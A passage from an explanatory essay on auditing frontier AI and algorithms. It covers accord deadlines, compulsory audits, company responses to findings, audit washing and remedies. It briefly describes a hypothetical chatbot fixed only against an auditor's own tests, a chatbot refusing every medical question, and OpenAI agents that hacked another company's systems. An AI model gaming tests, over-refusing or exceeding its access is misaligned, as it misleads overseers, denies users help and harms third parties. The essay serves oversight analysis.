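| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
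| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The pledges remain voluntary, and no date is fixed for the auditors to finish their work. The deadlines also come in an odd order, since a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs the minimum standards the auditor will judge it against. The board committee is due to hold its first meeting by the day those standards are due. The auditor may have little or nothing to report by then, so the committee may review little more than the company's plans.

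Hiring the auditor early has some merit, because the auditor can point out a standard that is too vague to test before the company adopts it. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging partly their own work. The company could avoid this by publishing the draft standards and having someone other than the auditor comment on them.

The auditor's task has also become less clear. In September, it was to assess whether the company's controls worked. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it is "to monitor model safety". An auditor could assess controls once a year from documents, interviews and a sample of tests, whereas monitoring suggests continuous access to the models. Each company can apparently choose either interpretation.

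In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the broader complaint that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from tighter rules on who can do the work.

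The accord may still matter because six named companies have made the same promise with the same deadline, so journalists can ask each of them in January whom it hired and on what terms. *Gender Shades* relied on a similar public comparison between competitors. This will work only if the companies answer, and it leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop advanced models.

### The dispute over compulsory audits

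Supporters of compulsory audits point out that companies now choose who tests their models and what the public learns. Because companies choose differently, buyers and officials can't compare the results, and a company with something to hide can decline an audit. A law could make every large developer submit to an audit and report it in the same way. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, proposing a national clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. It overstates the problem by saying that safety claims about AI rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select, since government institutes test some models and uninvited auditors test others. But the claim is nearly true of the most sensitive tests.

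The premise about refusal is strong. Only a legal duty can make an unwilling company undergo an audit, and unwilling companies are the ones a regulator most needs to know about. The premise about comparison is weaker. New York's law fixes a metric and lists what reports must contain, but so few employers publish reports that they can't be used to compare employers in general. The European template shows that a common format doesn't by itself produce a common standard of judgement.

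Critics reply that the science isn't ready. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessment has benefits, but that it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. A law that required today's tests could leave auditors running them long after they stopped being informative. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, says the right mix of assessments depends on how close a model is to a dangerous level of ability, how people will use it and what expertise the company already has. It wants testing methods to develop alongside longer-term standards.

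This is a good argument against writing a particular test or pass mark into a statute, but not against all compulsory audits. Auditors can already determine whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, kept the records and followed its own release procedure. A law could require audits of those facts now and leave the tests of dangerous abilities to an agency that can revise them. Illinois has until its audits begin in 2028 to do this, and could borrow from the standards that California's working groups produce.

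Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. Based on estimates from Brundage and colleagues, an audit at the lowest assurance level would cost a company just above the Illinois threshold 0.06% to 0.12% of its revenue. Cost matters much more for a small employer that buys a hiring tool, though employers can share an audit of the same tool. Experienced auditors are in shorter supply than money. If six companies and several states all want auditors in the same year, some of the work will go to firms with little experience of testing AI.

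Critics worry that a weak audit gives false comfort. A company can use it to reassure customers or to argue in court that it took reasonable care, and may then face less pressure than if there had been no audit. Supporters answer that auditors have reputations to lose. The Transparency Coalition gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But the example supports the critics at least as well, because the fear of collapse didn't stop Andersen from approving the accounts.

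According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important ways harm arises, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Checking for these three failures is a useful way to test the rules in force.

New York's law does badly on the first. Its audits measure selection rates by race and sex, but omit age, disability and whether the tool picks good candidates. The center itself says the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Illinois act and the White House accord do worse on the second, since they concentrate on catastrophes and misuse. Neither would do much for someone who is denied a loan or given bad medical advice by a chatbot. A law needn't cover everything, but a company that passes a catastrophic-risk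 audit shouldn't be able to advertise its product simply as "independently audited".

The accord is weakest on public disclosure, because its reports go to the company's own directors and the public gets only what the company chooses to announce. The Digital Services Act is strongest, because it requires the company to publish adverse findings along with its reply. Illinois could come close if its publication rules leave the auditor's main conclusions intact and the public version states what the auditor didn't examine.

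## Whether companies act on audit findings

A company can publish a critical audit, respond to it and still leave the system unchanged. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) found no guarantee that a company will fix the problems an audit reveals. Raji told The Markup that even a good audit may not lead to accountability.

### What counts as a response

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns to stop organisations using an algorithm. The real examples in this table come from that study.

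| Response | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The company accepts the finding or promises to look into it | Twitter said it was working on bias after users complained about how it cropped photographs |
| Fix to the tested item | The system stops failing the auditor's own tests | A chatbot refuses the auditor's requests but answers new ones of the same kind (hypothetical) |
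| Wider fix | The company deals with the cause, so similar cases improve too | Epic rebuilt its model for predicting sepsis in hospital patients, with different inputs and a different target |
| Withdrawal | The company or its customer stops using the system | Twitter later dropped the cropping algorithm |
| Regulatory action | A court or agency orders a change or imposes a penalty | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years |

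If an auditor retests a system using only the original requests, a narrow fix can look like a general one. Suppose a chatbot answers 40 of an auditor's 200 dangerous requests, or 20%, and the company then announces a repair. In a retest the chatbot refuses all 200, so the repair appears complete. But when the auditor sends 200 new requests of the same kind, the chatbot answers 36 of them, or 18%.

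Even a real improvement may not result from the audit. The company may already have been working on the fault, or may have replaced the whole model on its usual schedule. A company may also act on an audit without saying so, to avoid alerting attackers to a weakness or making an admission that could be used against it in a lawsuit.

An auditor who finds many minor faults could estimate the audit's effect by telling the company about a random half of them immediately and the other half four weeks later. Suppose there are 40 faults, and after four weeks the company has fixed 12 of the 20 it was told about and 4 of the other 20. The company would probably have fixed about 4 of the 12 anyway, so the audit accounts for roughly 8. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The method would understate the effect if one repair fixed faults in both halves, and it is unsuitable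 for any fault that could seriously hurt someone during the delay.

### The Belfer Center's count

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, looks for public evidence that companies responded to evaluation findings. It uses a subset of the findings from reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

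| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that they could track | 211 |
| Tracked findings that met their criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a qualifying company response | 154 (86.0%) |

Each of the 211 findings had to rest on empirical evidence and concern an identifiable model or developer. It also had to describe a possible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks, which makes it harder for the companies to call the findings irrelevant. The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance.

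They counted a response only if the company took a specific and proportionate measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly connect it to the finding. Acknowledging the finding was not enough, and neither was a repair that the company made silently or announced without mentioning the evaluation. Of the 179 findings, 25 (14.0%) received a qualifying response.

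It doesn't follow that companies ignored the other 86%. The share of findings with a qualifying response depends on two things:

share with a documented response = share acted on × share of those actions that the company documents

Companies documented acting on 14% of the findings and credited the evaluators, but nobody knows what share they acted on in total or how many of those actions they documented this way. If they documented and credited every action, they acted on 14% of the findings. If they did so for half of their actions, they acted on 28%, and if they did so for one in five, they acted on 70%. Megvii, for example, improved its product after *Gender Shades* but apparently never said that it was responding to the audit, so its improvement wouldn't have counted toward the 14%.

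Some of the 154 may have other innocent explanations. A company may have had good grounds to dispute a finding, or may have already retired the model. For findings from August 2026, companies had less than four months to respond before the study appeared. But the 25 documented responses could make the companies look more responsive than they were, since a measure can fail, or a company can credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned.

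The Belfer Center researchers conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to audit findings in ways that others can verify and attribute to those findings. The data support this conclusion, but they don't show that companies ignore 86% of serious findings. The lack of public evidence matters even if the companies did act, because a hospital choosing a chatbot can't rely on a repair it doesn't know about.

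The results for governments are easier to interpret. The researchers documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 tracked findings (19%), but binding action in only one case. Orders and fines are usually public, so finding no record of one is much stronger evidence that it didn't happen than finding no record of a software repair.

Outsiders could learn more by retesting the 154. If a fault is still present in the version people use, the company hasn't fixed it, whatever it may have done in private. If the fault is gone, they could ask the company when and why it made the change. Some cases would stay unresolved because evaluators can't retest closed models that companies have retired.

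### Which audits lead to change

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) compared audits by different kinds of organisation, reviewing 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 along with work by journalists, campaign groups, government bodies, law firms and consultancies. They concluded that only some audits lead to accountability, and that the effects of academic audits are often unclear. Academics seldom called for a particular change when they presented their results. The word "accountability" appeared in 14% of the abstracts of academic audits of products and models, while some form of the word "bias" appeared in about a third.

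Journalists had the most impact. The review credits investigations by ProPublica and The Markup with inspiring regulatory action, including a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing ads. Campaign groups often succeeded through the courts. In Idaho, the ACLU won an injunction against algorithmic cuts to welfare for people with developmental disabilities, and the British legal group Foxglove helped end the use of a visa-sorting algorithm.

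Birhane and colleagues think these audits worked because they named a target and made a specific demand, and because the auditors could attract publicity or use the law. Whether an audit took place before or after a product's release seemed to matter less. This is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of journalists and campaigners. The researchers found academic studies by searching conference proceedings, which gave them hundreds of ordinary papers, but they chose prominent newsrooms and campaign groups. A fairer comparison would include forgotten investigations. The researchers also counted media coverage as a kind of impact, and a newspaper investigation gets coverage almost automatically.

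An audit can be one of several pressures on a company, as it was at HireVue. Around the time of its audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the company said it would stop using facial analysis in its hiring tools. But Birhane and colleagues point out that it did so only after a campaign group had filed a formal complaint with the FTC, so crediting the change to the audit alone would overstate the audit's effect.

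### Why organisations abandon algorithms

Of the 40 algorithms that Johnson and colleagues studied, 24 had been abandoned in at least one place. The researchers chose well-documented cases from many fields, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often campaigns against algorithms succeed. They were looking for patterns in how the campaigns unfolded. Typically, someone discovered the algorithm or a harm it caused, critics gathered and publicised evidence, and the owner eventually responded and decided what to do.

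Large audits were among the most effective ways of gathering evidence, but publicity often determined whether the owner replied. Oregon's human services department had been running a pilot to predict child maltreatment for four years, and decided to halt it two weeks after an Associated Press story. Private conversations seemed to achieve less. Zoom users had complained that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin, but the company responded only when one complaint went viral. It then invited the writer to a call, and the public never learned what it had promised. (The cases that became public may also have been more serious, so publicity may not explain the whole difference.)

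Some owners of AI systems first responded by attacking the critic. When an Instagram user described harmful advice from a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, a vice-president of the association accused her of lying. The vice-president retracted the accusation after an outcry, and the association abandoned the chatbot.

Chatbots like this one are relatively easy to withdraw, because nothing else depends on them and their users can see the faults. An algorithm that allocates welfare is much harder to remove. The people it affects may not know it exists, and the agency needs another way to make decisions the next day. Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice. Courts could force the others to stop using theirs, but that took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care had been cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before reaching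 a settlement.

Withdrawing a system also doesn't help the people it has already harmed unless someone reopens their cases, and few owners did. Oregon, for example, didn't reopen closed child-welfare investigations. Britain, however, replaced the school-leaving grades an algorithm had assigned in 2020 with grades based on teachers' assessments.

Even if an audit leads one customer to drop a product, the product can survive elsewhere, and the audit may do nothing for other customers. After Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Another police-technology company later bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property and still maintains versions of the algorithms. When Arkansas lost a case over its home-care algorithm, the state paid the whole $460,000 settlement, so the supplier had little reason to change what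 it sold to others.

Johnson and colleagues relied on public documents, and few owners explained their decisions. Some owners may have dropped an algorithm because it cost too much or didn't work.

### Audit washing

Some critics think audits can make matters worse by lending approval to systems that remain harmful. This is usually called audit washing, as in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. A company hires an auditor, limits what the auditor examines, and advertises the result. Customers and officials then assume someone has dealt with the problem, so they stop pressing for changes.

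HireVue is the standard example. ORCAA examined a test for early-career candidates, and HireVue's press release quoted ORCAA as finding that the predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". When critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit, it replied that the press release had specified the scenario and that the report was public. Readers had to accept a non-disclosure agreement to see the report. Birhane and colleagues say that HireVue defined the audit's scope, but the company's chief data scientist told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on one use.

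HireVue used a narrow audit for publicity, but the case doesn't show that doing so reduces the pressure on a company to change. The press release drew more criticism, so if it was an attempt at audit washing, it partly failed. Successful attempts would go unnoticed, so it is impossible to tell from known cases how common they are.

Defenders of auditing reply that the problem is weak audits. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that internal audits easily become "safety-washing". They consider external audits better, but say these need credible standards, which industry can't write for itself. Raji and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from audits of companies' social and environmental records, where vague criteria risk turning certificates into "cheap talk". Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, draw on financial auditing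 and want governments to require audits by professionals who follow set standards under public oversight.

Better standards would make false approval harder, but they wouldn't fully answer the objection. An accurate surveillance system may do more harm than an inaccurate one, and an audit of its error rates could help to sell it. Birhane and colleagues accept that audits can't deal with some harms, such as the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power.

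The auditor can at least keep the right to correct the company in public. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, said she couldn't comment on the HireVue audit, so readers didn't hear from the person best placed to judge whether the press release was fair. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, has suggested requiring companies to disclose audit reports as listed companies disclose their accounts, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Anyone could then compare the report with the company's public claims about it.

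### Who has to prove what

A different objection comes from people who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Experts disagree about whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale.
2. When experts seriously disagree about such a danger, the company creating it should have to show that its work is safe before continuing.
3. Under the present system of evaluations, the company may continue unless someone else shows that a model is dangerous.
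4. Evaluations therefore put the burden of proof on the public, and make an unacceptable arrangement look responsible.

Suppose a chatbot is allowed to fail on at most one in 10,000 dangerous requests, and it refuses 300 in a row during testing. That is too few to confirm that it meets the limit. The company can release it anyway if critics have the burden of proof, but needs about 30,000 refusals in a row first if the burden is on the company.

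Kalkar and colleagues point out that the companies also largely control the evidence and how people interpret it. A critic who must prove danger with evidence that the company selects is in a weak position. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether even Anthropic's offer of independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

One reply is that evaluators didn't put the burden of proof on the public. In most countries a company may sell a new product unless a law forbids it, with or without evaluators. Evaluations may also help shift the burden to companies, because legislators find it easier to require a test that already exists. American drug law made this shift in stages: makers of new drugs have had to submit evidence of safety since 1938 and of effectiveness since 1962. The European and Illinois rules on frontier AI already require developers to assess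 their own risks.

Critics argue that voluntary evaluations use money and talent that could go into campaigning for binding rules, and that evaluators who need access avoid offending the companies. The Belfer Center identifies only one case of binding action in three and a half years of published findings, which gives the critics some support. But it doesn't show that more binding action would have happened without the evaluations.

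The main disagreement is over the second premise. Someone who accepts it should want developers to stop until they can make a convincing case for safety, which may not be possible with current methods. Some of the critics would welcome that pause. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or that a pause would bring its own dangers, will want a burden of proof that grows with a model's abilities. Both should agree that an evaluation that found nothing isn't permission to proceed. When auditors can't establish that a model meets the limit, they can help by saying so instead of writing "we found no evidence of danger".

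### Making companies answer

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. Such procedures give some bodies more power than others. The US National Transportation Safety Board can't order anyone to follow the recommendations it makes after an accident, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to those addressed to the department. The Food and Drug Administration can order a recall of dangerous food if the company won't recall it voluntarily.

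| Remedy | Which audits make it possible | What record would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to reply | Mandated audits by law, commissioned ones by contract; an uninvited auditor can only publish the company's silence | Dates of the finding and the reply, and whether the reply accepts or disputes the finding |
| Published repair plan | Mandated and commissioned audits with publication terms agreed beforehand | Promised changes and dates, compared with what the company did |
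| Retest | Any audit whose auditor still has access and has kept some tests private | Results before and after, on old and new tests |
| Power to compel | Mandated audits backed by a regulator; a court can also act on an uninvited audit | Orders issued, obeyed and overturned on appeal, and retests after each order |

A deadline for replying to audit findings is the easiest of these measures to introduce, and the Digital Services Act already makes large platforms publish their replies to audit recommendations. The company should have to accept the finding, dispute it with evidence, or give a reason for leaving the fault in place. Otherwise it could meet the deadline with a reply that doesn't address the finding.

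A useful repair plan includes the cause, the change, the date and the test that will show whether the change worked. A promise such as "We will continue to improve our safeguards" includes none of these. If the details would help an attacker, the company can give the full plan to a regulator and publish only the date and the test result.

Someone other than the company should do the retest. It should use new questions, as in the chatbot example, and check for side effects, since a chatbot that refuses every medical question will pass a test for dangerous medical advice. Surprise measurements by a second team made the pollution audits in Gujarat harder to fake, and surprise retests could make it harder for companies to falsely claim that they have fixed a problem.

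An outside account isn't enough to show whether a company has fixed internal faults. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes assessments by evaluators with employee-like access, which METR first tried in March 2026. Evaluators have also used such access to investigate OpenAI agents that had hacked another company's production systems. Evaluators who stayed or returned could check whether a company had changed the controls on the agents it uses internally, which customers can't see.

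A company that refuses to act on audit findings has to be compelled. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Democrats introduced in the US Congress in 2019, would have made companies audit their algorithms and address any bias before using them, but it never came to a vote. Britain's data-protection regulator can compel companies to act. Birhane and colleagues report that it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data and told Clearview AI to stop processing the personal data of people in Britain. A regulator can be wrong, so a company should be able to appeal and ask for a second test. If the hazard is serious, the regulator should be able to restrict the system during the appeal.

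A duty to fix the problems an audit finds could discourage voluntary audits. O'Neil said that when companies' lawyers turned her down, it was usually because an audit might find a problem the company couldn't fix, and the company could no longer claim not to have known about it. A duty to repair would add to that worry, so it suits audits required by law, which companies can't decline. In a commissioned audit, the parties could agree on a deadline for repairs and a retest before anyone knows the results.

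A regulator could show whether companies act on audit findings by keeping a public log that tracks each serious finding from the day the company learned of it to the last retest. The main figure should be the share of findings that a retest confirms were fixed by the deadline. If a company replies to all 50 findings on time but fixes only 10, that share is 20%, even though its reply rate is 100%. The auditor, not the company, should decide which findings are serious, and the log should record how much access the auditor had. Otherwise, a company could raise its repair rate by limiting what auditors can find.
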